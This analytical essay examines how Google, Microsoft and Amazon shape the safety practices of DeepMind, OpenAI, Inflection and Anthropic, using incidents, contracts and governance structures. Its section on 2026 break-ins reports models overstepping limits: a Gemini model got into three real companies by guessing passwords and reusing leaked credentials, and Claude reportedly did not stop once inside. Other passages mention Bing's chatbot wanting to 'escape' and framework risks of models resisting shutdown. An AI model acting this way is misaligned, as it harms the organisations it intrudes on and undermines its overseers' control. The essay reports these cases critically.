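Being part of Google gives the lab's safeguards a wider reach than most independent labs could manage, because a protection built into Gemini covers everyone who uses the model in a Google product. Google also adds protections to the products themselves. When Gemini carries out tasks on websites in Chrome, a second model reviews each proposed action and can block any that don't fit the user's request. The user must also confirm payments and social media posts. If these checks work well, rivals that sell browsing agents may have to match them. It's hard to tell how much of this the lab initiated, though,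 and the checks mainly protect users from fraud and mistakes, which Google has a business reason to prevent anyway.

But that reach also means that releasing a model before the safety paperwork is ready affects all those users at once.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It said the model beat rival systems by "meaningful margins" on standard tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at the White House two years earlier to provide safety reports for all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. Google had also signed the Seoul commitments, which included reporting publicly on risks and on the involvement of outside testers.

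| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model without a model card |
| 3 April | Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, calls the release "experimental" and says a card will follow the full launch |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with the results of specific tests |
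| Late June | Google appears to publish a longer technical report |
| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians protest in an open letter |

The explanation that the release was experimental is not very convincing. Days before Doshi gave it, Google had offered the model free to hundreds of millions of users, saying "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", as TIME reports. She also said Google had already run its safety tests. If so, it could presumably have published at least a summary of the results.

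In a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI UK, the parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected that Google would not say whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google later told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its public release. The institute's late access is more worrying than the late paperwork, because testing that starts after a release can't inform the decision to release. Google's own tests found that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though not to a level Google considered dangerous.

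Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers had checked the model. A Google product executive had explained the delay and the lab's spokesperson defended it, so there is no sign that the lab wanted to publish sooner and Google stopped it. The lab most likely accepted a schedule that suited Google's products.

Independent labs missed their deadlines that year too. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on Deep Research, its tool for writing long research summaries, which is as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, notes that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his organisation had picked Google partly because it was nearby. The episode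 is good evidence that a safety-minded lab inside a parent company can miss its own standards, but it gives little reason to think the parent was the cause.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. According to its *Progress Report*, it published an account at launch of how it had tested the model against its framework, gave the AI Security Institute early access, and named several of the outside evaluators. The protest may have helped, but by then the EU's code of practice also called for companies to document their risk assessments.

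The parliamentarians had also wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Version 3.1 of the framework largely uses that definition to decide which models need testing. Only small, private releases can skip the full assessment, so Google could no longer exempt a model with hundreds of millions of users by calling it experimental. But the framework still sets no deadline for publishing the results.

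### The weapons pledge

Google's weapons pledge is a clearer case of the parent company making the decision. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the promise on 4 February 2025, the same day Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its safety framework. Google has since said the change reflects its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI.

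The pledge was part of Google's company-wide principles, so the lab couldn't keep or withdraw it alone. But Hassabis co-wrote the announcement with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and they argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. DeepMind's founders had wanted to rule out military use when they sold the company. Hassabis may have changed his mind as the international situation changed, or he may have gone along with a decision he couldn't prevent, and as a subsidiary's chief executive he would probably have signed the announcement either way.

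Google's ownership isn't needed to explain the reversal, since OpenAI, which had no parent company, had dropped its blanket ban on military use a year earlier. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same governments and many of the same customers, although Hassabis could have kept the ban if he had controlled the company.

### Hassabis as a public voice

Working for Google hasn't stopped Hassabis from talking about the dangers of AI. In 2023 he, Altman and Amodei signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He is a Nobel laureate with a reputation of his own, and he spent more than thirty hours talking with his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Google benefits from having someone so respected lead its AI research,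 which gives him some protection if he says something the company doesn't like.

Belonging to a parent company can limit a lab when a general warning has to become a specific commitment. After Amodei's September essay, Hassabis backed the idea of slowing down, but only Altman matched the promise of embedded evaluators. Altman could commit all of OpenAI within hours, while Hassabis runs one part of a much larger company and might have needed approval from his superiors. This explanation is only partly satisfying, because Musk controls xAI and didn't match the promise either.

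Google also signed the July letter against restricting open-weight models, but Anthropic refused to. Hassabis may well have agreed with the letter. If he didn't, saying so would have meant contradicting his employer in public, and there is no well-known case of him doing that over a bill or a contract. Amodei doesn't need Google's permission to oppose it, even though Google is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

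### The break-ins of 2026

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a security test, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company, without noticing that a real company had the same name. The model wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it did. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it found login details in a public repository and used them.

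Irregular ran the tests behind similar incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and says it notified the labs in late July. Anthropic published an account of its own models' break-ins on 30 July. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The test had taken place four months earlier, but Google seems to have learned of the break-ins at the end of July, so it kept quiet for about seven weeks.

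Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three cases and Google had made sure the affected companies knew. Google also told the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google saw no need to tell the public because its safeguards had worked as intended. Adkins works for Google's security organisation, and security teams often handle incidents privately if nobody has suffered serious damage. The parent company spoke for the lab, though there's no evidence that Hassabis wanted to disclose the break-ins earlier.

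The framework didn't require Google to announce anything. Under it, Google aims to inform only governments, and only if a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with. A company can follow that rule and still leave rivals and the public unaware of a fault in a test that several labs were using.

Anthropic had reasons besides its independence to be more open. Its incidents were worse, since Claude didn't stop when it realised it was inside real companies' systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed its own failures first, so Anthropic could expect questions, and silence would have been awkward for a company that markets itself on safety. The most useful comparison is Meta, which, like Google, is a large technology company with many other businesses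 to protect. Meta disclosed its case before Google did, so size alone doesn't explain Google's silence.

The difference still slightly supports the case against absorption. Anthropic's early account put pressure on other developers to check their tests and explain what had happened. Google's incident was less alarming, since its model stopped by itself, and Google could have used it as an example of good behaviour. But a newspaper reported the incident first, so Google's explanation sounded like an excuse.

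### What rivals took from DeepMind

Rivals copied at least one important method from DeepMind after Google bought it in 2014, so being absorbed did not end the lab's influence. In 2017 researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, including Amodei, published the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They had people compare two short clips of an AI system's behaviour, trained a second model to predict which clip people would prefer, and used its predictions to reward the system. They wanted a way to teach goals that are hard to write down, which is partly a safety problem.

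Most major developers later used versions of this method to train chatbots. It does well on the first three tests of influence, because DeepMind was among the first to work on it, rivals copied the method itself, and researchers openly cited the work. But OpenAI deserves at least as much credit, and companies had a commercial reason to adopt the method because it makes chatbots far more useful. This case shows that a lab inside Google could help create an industry norm when following it was profitable.

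DeepMind also helped to develop the idea behind safety frameworks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published by Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and colleagues in May 2023, four months before Anthropic's first safety policy, proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results in decisions about training, release and security. But Shevlane's co-authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR's predecessor, which had already tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, so the idea came from a community more than from one lab. Anthropic then turned it into a company commitment, while DeepMind did not publish its own framework until a year after the paper.

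A year's delay is consistent with the view that a parent company slows a lab's commitments without slowing its research much. A lab needs much less permission to propose a rule in a paper than to promise that Google's most important product will follow it. But Google was also merging two labs that year, which could have caused the delay by itself.

Later additions to Google's framework look less original. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that version 3.0, from September 2025, added risks from models that might resist being shut down or modified, and from models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs, which the company calls "harmful manipulation". OpenAI had included persuasion in its first framework in 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. The EU's code of practice, published two months before version 3.0, lists harmful manipulation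 and loss of control among the risks companies must assess. On the fourth test, European regulation explains Google's choice better than leadership by the lab does, and it would also explain why a rival added the same risks.

Google DeepMind may have moved before Anthropic on one less welcome change. It made its protocols conditional on what other developers did, a year before Anthropic's rewrite. But Anthropic's stated reasons don't depend on Google's example, so the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic copied it.

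### The DeepMind that nobody can observe

Measuring what Google's purchase changed would require knowing what DeepMind would have done without it. The lab might have kept its ban on military work and published its safety tests on time. It might also have run out of money before it could train frontier models, or sold itself to another company on worse terms. Comparing the lab before and after the purchase doesn't help much, because in 2014 no company had a safety framework to follow or a chatbot to document.

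The 2023 merger seems to offer a better comparison, but it came only months after ChatGPT, which made the whole industry more competitive and more secretive. OpenAI, which had no parent company, also became less open over the same years. Some of Google's apparent effect on DeepMind is therefore probably due to commercial competition among all the labs.

Google's purchase also affected the independent labs one would compare DeepMind with. Elon Musk has said he helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared Google's control of AI after it bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later came from OpenAI. Part of the pressure that independent labs now put on Google may therefore exist because Google bought DeepMind.

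Better evidence would come from a dispute in which the lab wanted to delay a model and Google wanted to release it, or the reverse. Google has good reason to settle such disputes privately, so outsiders would probably learn of one only through a leak or a resignation.

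## Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Inflection

Google owns DeepMind, but Microsoft never bought either of the two labs it worked with most closely. It began financing OpenAI in 2019 and gained influence there through contracts. In March 2024 it hired most of the staff of Inflection, a much smaller lab, but the company continued to exist. Both labs had made public promises about safety, so their histories help show how much a lab can give up to a larger company without being sold.

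### How Microsoft gained its leverage

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and in exchange became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology.

The investment also gave Microsoft a veto over any restructuring or merger, according to court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed. Such changes needed the approval of investors who had put in a majority of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85%. But Microsoft had no seat on the non-profit's board, which could still dismiss OpenAI's chief executive.

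Microsoft's money affected OpenAI's priorities too. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, noted in 2022 that the goal people there cited most was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach it to keep Microsoft investing. Microsoft put in another $10 billion in January 2023. TIME reported that the agreement entitled Microsoft to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.

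Most of the exhibits come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. His lawyers chose them to support his case, so they probably make Microsoft look more powerful than a full record would.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

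By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they stood to lose. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, was among them.

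Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. People who resign from a start-up usually lose their unvested shares and can't take its technology or computers with them. But Microsoft could compensate OpenAI's employees for their shares, already had a licence to the technology, and owned the data centres. If the board had stood firm, much the same people might have continued much the same work inside Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority. That outcome would have done very little for a director worried about safety.

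Microsoft could also have withheld computing power and money it had committed but not yet delivered, as Kahn (2023) explained in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*. No threat to do so has come to light. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella said Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. He later testified that hiring the team wasn't his preferred outcome, but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse.

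On Tuesday, while negotiating his return, Altman messaged Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. The messages, which GeekWire later saw with most of the redactions removed, show that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later did. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Larry Summers too risky, but Summers became a director anyway. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem.

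Altman returned that night. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that Nadella had called for changes to OpenAI's governance, telling an interviewer that "surprises are bad". Microsoft then received the right to observe board meetings without voting, but gave it up in July 2024, according to Meyer (2024) in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s*.

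Microsoft had help in reversing Altman's firing. Venture capitalists also pressed for his return, and many employees held valuable shares. The directors also explained themselves badly. They never told the public that a specific model was dangerous or that Altman had broken a specific safety rule. If they had, they might have kept more of their staff. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that a partner without a vote can help overturn a board, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a real dispute over safety.

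### The merger with Anthropic

During the crisis, OpenAI's board asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and raised the possibility of merging OpenAI with Anthropic. A source quoted in Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* said he quickly turned down the job. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). He said "practical obstacles" had ended the talks, and Marketing AI Institute thinks these were probably the two companies' agreements with their investors. Sutskever also said that Helen Toner, a director, had suggested the merger, which she publicly denied.

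Microsoft's veto covered mergers, so it could probably have blocked one between OpenAI and Anthropic. If Microsoft had agreed, Anthropic's leaders would have been running the best-known AI company two months after publishing their Responsible Scaling Policy. They could have applied the policy to ChatGPT directly instead of hoping OpenAI would imitate it. But they would have depended on the investor and employees who had just defeated OpenAI's board.

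The merger would also have ended the competition between the two labs, and Amodei thinks such competition is how good practices spread. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's senior safety researchers, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which he could do only because it was still a separate employer.

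### Microsoft and OpenAI's safety work

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after the crisis, when it still depended heavily on Microsoft. This is good evidence that a lab can keep setting an example while relying on a partner. The crisis doesn't seem to have prompted the framework, because Microsoft had already mentioned in its paper for the Bletchley summit earlier that autumn that OpenAI was working on a "Risk-Informed Development Policy".

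The same paper describes a Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran together. They set up its review process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff from both companies prepared the evidence for the board, which reviewed GPT-4 and other models. Microsoft then did its own safety review of each product that used a model. The joint reviews began two years before Anthropic published its policy, but the two companies don't appear to have published their thresholds, so rivals had little to copy.

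Microsoft doesn't seem to have silenced OpenAI on policy. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency for powerful AI models in May 2023, and Microsoft published its own proposals for governing AI later that month. Microsoft also supported licensing by the time of the Bletchley summit. Neither company has said that it persuaded the other, and both might have expected to cope with licensing better than smaller competitors.

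Microsoft's influence was less benign when caution would have delayed one of its own products. OpenAI warned it to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to its Bing search engine because the model could give inaccurate and unpredictable answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*. Microsoft released a preview in February 2023 anyway. The chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft says it and OpenAI had tested the model extensively beforehand, and Microsoft later limited the length of conversations. Nobody suffered serious harm, but Microsoft's licence let it release OpenAI's newest model to the public sooner than OpenAI reportedly thought wise.

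Microsoft also reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India before the model's release, without the joint safety board's approval. Windows Central relays a report that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test when he had the chance, although OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". That doesn't show which model it was using there two years later.

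If the report is accurate, Microsoft bypassed the one safety body it shared with OpenAI, and OpenAI's directors couldn't object because they didn't know. But the directors were often poorly informed for reasons that had nothing to do with Microsoft. Two of them learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. OpenAI needed better internal controls as well as more freedom from Microsoft.

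### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. Microsoft could veto the change under the companies' 2019 agreement, and OpenAI would lose a large investment led by SoftBank if it didn't finish by the end of the year. OpenAI and Microsoft closed a deal in October and changed the terms again six months later.

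| Source of leverage | November 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Microsoft is OpenAI's main provider | OpenAI may buy elsewhere, but commits to $250 billion more of Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Sales through other clouds | Restricted | Allowed for some products | Allowed for all products |
| Licence to models and products | Ends for future models if OpenAI's board declares that it has built AGI | Runs to 2032, with or without AGI | Runs to 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
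| Financial interest | 49% of profits until Microsoft recovers its investment | A stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion | Still a major shareholder, with a cap on its share of OpenAI's revenue |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a person. Until 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI, and declaring it might have let OpenAI end or change Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. Under the new terms, an independent panel must verify any declaration. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products whether or not AGI is verified, "with appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI gained the freedom to buy computing power elsewhere but lost a way to keep its most powerful systems from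 its largest partner. Someone mainly worried about catastrophic risk might not consider that a good trade.

The October agreement also suggests that earlier contracts had limited how OpenAI could release its models, since Microsoft announced that OpenAI was "now able to" release some of them for anyone to download. A lab that needs a partner's permission to release models this way isn't fully independent, even if the restriction happens to keep risky models out of circulation.

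OpenAI then began to rely on more companies. Six days after the October deal, it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it would dispute that arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, and OpenAI agreed to keep paying it a share of revenue until 2030 (Microsoft, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the rate is still 20%, according to a source who spoke to CNBC. If Microsoft withheld computing power in a dispute, OpenAI could now buy more of it from others, though perhaps not quickly enough to replace everything.

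Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had outsourced much of its core AI development and taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. This dependence gave OpenAI bargaining power even when it had only one major supplier.

OpenAI's safety promises haven't clearly tracked its dependence on Microsoft. It published its framework when Microsoft had the most leverage, and added its competitor clause before the restructuring. Its partial pause and its promise on embedded evaluators came when it depended less on Microsoft, but also just after the attack on Hugging Face.

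### Inflection and its White House commitments

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. In July 2023 Inflection made voluntary commitments at the White House with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, including with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and help people recognise AI-generated content. Many of the promises applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available.

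Eight months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's technology, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. The company survived under new management and turned to selling AI to businesses. That September, Britain's competition regulator approved the deal after deciding that it counted as a merger even though Microsoft had bought no shares.

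Siegler, a technology commentator, thinks Microsoft got the idea for the Inflection deal from its November 2023 plan to hire OpenAI's staff. He says nearly all of Microsoft's rivals have since copied the structure. Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept, and Google with Character.AI. The Inflection deal therefore influenced the industry, though the practice that spread was a way of absorbing labs.

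A quasi-merger can leave a lab's safety promises with little effect even if no one breaks them. Inflection never publicly withdrew its commitments, but without most of its researchers it was no longer trying to build the most powerful models, so its promises about such models hardly applied. It also signed the Seoul commitments two months after losing its staff, but it isn't among the twelve companies that METR counts as having published frameworks.

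When Suleyman and his colleagues joined Microsoft, it had already made the same White House commitments as Inflection and added some of its own. By the autumn of 2023, it was preparing to have outside experts test any highly capable models it trained itself, including for biological and cyber risks. The new team made this plan more relevant because Microsoft now had more people who could train such models.

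There is little evidence that the ties to OpenAI and Inflection changed Microsoft's safety practice. Microsoft had set up its team for attacking its own AI systems in 2018, and the joint safety board in 2021. It published its safety framework in time for the Seoul deadline, as several other companies did, and Stelling and colleagues gave the framework only a median score.

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division responsible for consumer products such as Copilot and Bing. This gave him influence over products with far more users than Inflection ever had. In November 2025 he announced a team to develop what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. But he was also helping Microsoft become another competitor at the frontier, which its October agreement with OpenAI had given it more freedom to do. Rivals don't seem to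 have adopted any particular safety practice because of him.

Inflection had little influence to lose, though. It made its White House commitments on the same day as six other companies, at the government's request, and no major rival is known to have copied a safety practice from it, so its case can't show what would happen to a lab that others were already following. OpenAI had much more influence, but Microsoft never absorbed it.

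The two labs also differed in bargaining power. Microsoft's products relied on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could demand better terms, while Inflection's chatbot, Pi, never became a comparable business. Labs with weaker models or fewer customers are more likely to accept a deal like Inflection's, and they probably have less influence on rivals to begin with. If absorbed labs set few norms, their weakness before the deal may partly explain why.

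## Anthropic's dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Inflection had little to bargain with when Microsoft hired away its staff. Anthropic has popular models and far more money, but it relies more heavily on large technology companies than Inflection did. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, rent it computing power, and sell its Claude models to their cloud customers. All three also build models that compete with Claude. If one of them disliked a safety decision, it could try to use its shares, its data centres or its sales channel to press Anthropic to reverse it, though the shares would probably give it the least influence.

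### Where the figures come from

Press reports give different numbers for the same contracts, mostly because Anthropic's prospectus went through several versions. Reporters saw a confidential draft in September 2026. Anthropic filed the first public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, amended it in mid-November and issued the final prospectus on 19 November, when its shares began trading.

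| | September draft | Filing of 26 October | November amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with Google | $111 billion | $114.5 billion, through 2033 | – |
| Minimum spending with Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion, through 2036 | – |
| Minimum spending with Microsoft | $31 billion | $44.9 billion | – |
| Spending with SpaceX's AI business | – | Up to $120.5 billion | – |
| Share of sales through cloud companies | 47% in 2025 (Amazon and Google) | 48% in the first half of 2026 (all three), 11% in 2023 | – |
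| Amazon's stake | – | About 9% | 14.7% after the listing |
| Google's stake | – | At least 6.6% | 13.7% after the listing |

The draft's sales figure comes from a Reuters report that Business Standard ran as *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and its spending figures come from a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes. Bloomberg's analysis of the October filing also appeared in Hindustan Times as *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The November stakes come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

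Much of the apparent jump in the two companies' stakes within three weeks comes from how the stakes were counted. Bloomberg's October percentages left out convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon and Google converted some of their notes into shares for the listing, and Google also bought new shares. Anthropic then sold more shares to the public than it had planned, so the final percentages are probably slightly lower than those in the amendment.

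### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as ordinary shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth roughly $160 billion and Google's about $150 billion. Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, and court filings showed the same for Google in 2025.

Both investors' stakes are also capped, at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Each investor can waive its own cap, which weakens the protection for Anthropic. Amazon chose not to waive its cap. If it converted all its notes, it would own 23.8% of the company, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon's 14.7% stake is above 12%, so the cap is presumably based on a different measure of ownership from the one in the amendment. The investors'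 lack of votes matters more than the caps.

A shareholder without votes can still refuse to provide more money. By October, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google had invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion, tied to performance targets. It could put $10 billion of that into the listing instead. If the targets reward growth, Anthropic could lose some of the money by holding back a model for a long time. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could probably do without Google's remaining money.

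Amazon and Google could also sell their shares, although Amazon has to wait between six months and a year. A large sale would push down the price, but the seller would lose billions on its remaining shares. Both companies benefit if Anthropic prospers, so they are less likely to sabotage it but also less likely to welcome a long delay. There is no public evidence that either has used its investment to change an Anthropic safety decision.

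### Computing power

Anthropic has to pay its minimum commitments to the three cloud companies whether or not it uses the computers. Spread evenly from late 2026, these commitments come to roughly $16 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion, so it can afford these two contracts at its current size. But it also has $161.2 billion in equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, and expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips, which Google and other providers will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

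A supplier could use this dependence directly by hinting that deliveries might slow unless Anthropic released a model or dropped an objection. In the September draft, Anthropic warned investors that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". In October it added that moving work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. It might also struggle to find enough capacity elsewhere, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

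SpaceX is an unusual supplier because it owns Elon Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic may pay SpaceX more than the minimum it has committed to pay Google. Musk therefore has a financial reason to keep Anthropic running, but he could take the computing capacity back for his own models when the contract allows it.

The contracts also make any delay more expensive, because Anthropic keeps paying for the machines while it holds back a model. Its stock market listing makes a short delay easier to survive. Anthropic sold about $79 billion of new shares to the public and another $26 billion privately to seven technology companies. With the money it already had, that comes to about $237 billion before fees, more than three times what it owed on its commitments over the following twelve months. But it could not keep paying for several years without strong revenue,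 and Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights from states might require a pause that long.

Anthropic also relies on other companies for security. It trains and runs Claude in their data centres, so protecting the model's weights from theft depends partly on how well they guard their buildings and control their staff. Anthropic would probably need their help to adopt the strict security standard that it now only recommends to the industry. A partner that found the standard too expensive could delay a safeguard without objecting to it publicly.

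The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had paused AI training for a month and that four of its models had been involved in security failures. Evidently it could stop some work despite its contracts. No supplier is known to have complained, but they had little reason to, because Anthropic still owed them the minimum payments.

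### Selling Claude through rivals

A business that already uses Amazon's cloud can buy Claude through the same account. Amazon sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft do the same for their customers. This gives Anthropic access to sales networks that it would take years to build, and is a large part of why the company grew so fast.

Anthropic's sales through the cloud companies rose from 11% of revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, then barely changed in 2026, even though Microsoft had joined Amazon and Google. The dependence is large but no longer seems to be increasing quickly.

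The cost has kept rising. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar they collected in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* links to a report that puts revenue for that half-year at $16 billion. If 48% of that revenue, about $7.7 billion, came through the three cloud companies and they received nearly all the fees, they kept around 35 cents of each dollar. This estimate is rough because the fees also cover other partners, but it suggests that the companies gained bargaining power as Anthropic sold more through them.

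Anthropic also warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. This matters for safety because cloud customers can often switch models without switching suppliers. If Anthropic delayed a release by three months, or if Claude refused more requests than a competitor's model, customers could choose another model from the same cloud company. The cloud company could encourage them to switch by recommending its own model, without mentioning safety.

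But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, when nearly half its revenue was coming through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It gave up sales whose revenue they would have shared, and there is no sign that any of them punished it. They have good reason not to, since a cloud company that stopped offering Claude would lose some customers to the other two.

Selling Claude through the cloud companies has not kept Anthropic quiet on policy either. It refused to sign the letter on open-weight models that Microsoft and Google supported. But a single letter did the cloud companies no harm, so a better test would be a public dispute over a law that threatened their cloud business, or a government asking them to stop selling Claude.

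### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Public investors bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Together, the owners of these shares have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, however many shares exist. A single Class F share, which has no financial value, carries the other 50.1%. Founder LLC holds it for the seven founders, who each have one vote on how to use it.

A majority of the founders normally decides how the share votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if they can't agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. Amodei therefore doesn't have sole control of Anthropic, unlike Musk and Zuckerberg at their companies. The founders can keep their say while giving away nearly all their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

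The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, a majority of the board, and can remove them. It holds this power through its own special share. The founders' votes normally decide the other three seats. Together, the Trust and the founders can choose every director without consulting Amazon, Google or any public shareholder.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the Trust thought Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, it couldn't order him to stop. It could ask for that order from the directors it had elected, and replace them if they refused. The board could also dismiss him. Going through the board could work for a decision that takes months, but it might be too slow for one that takes days.

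It also depends on what the trustees know and care about. The Trust has five seats and had four members in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. They have impressive records, but none made a career in AI safety. thezvi calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. But trustees can learn the subject or hire advisers, and because they hold no shares in the company, they have less reason than its managers to ignore bad news.

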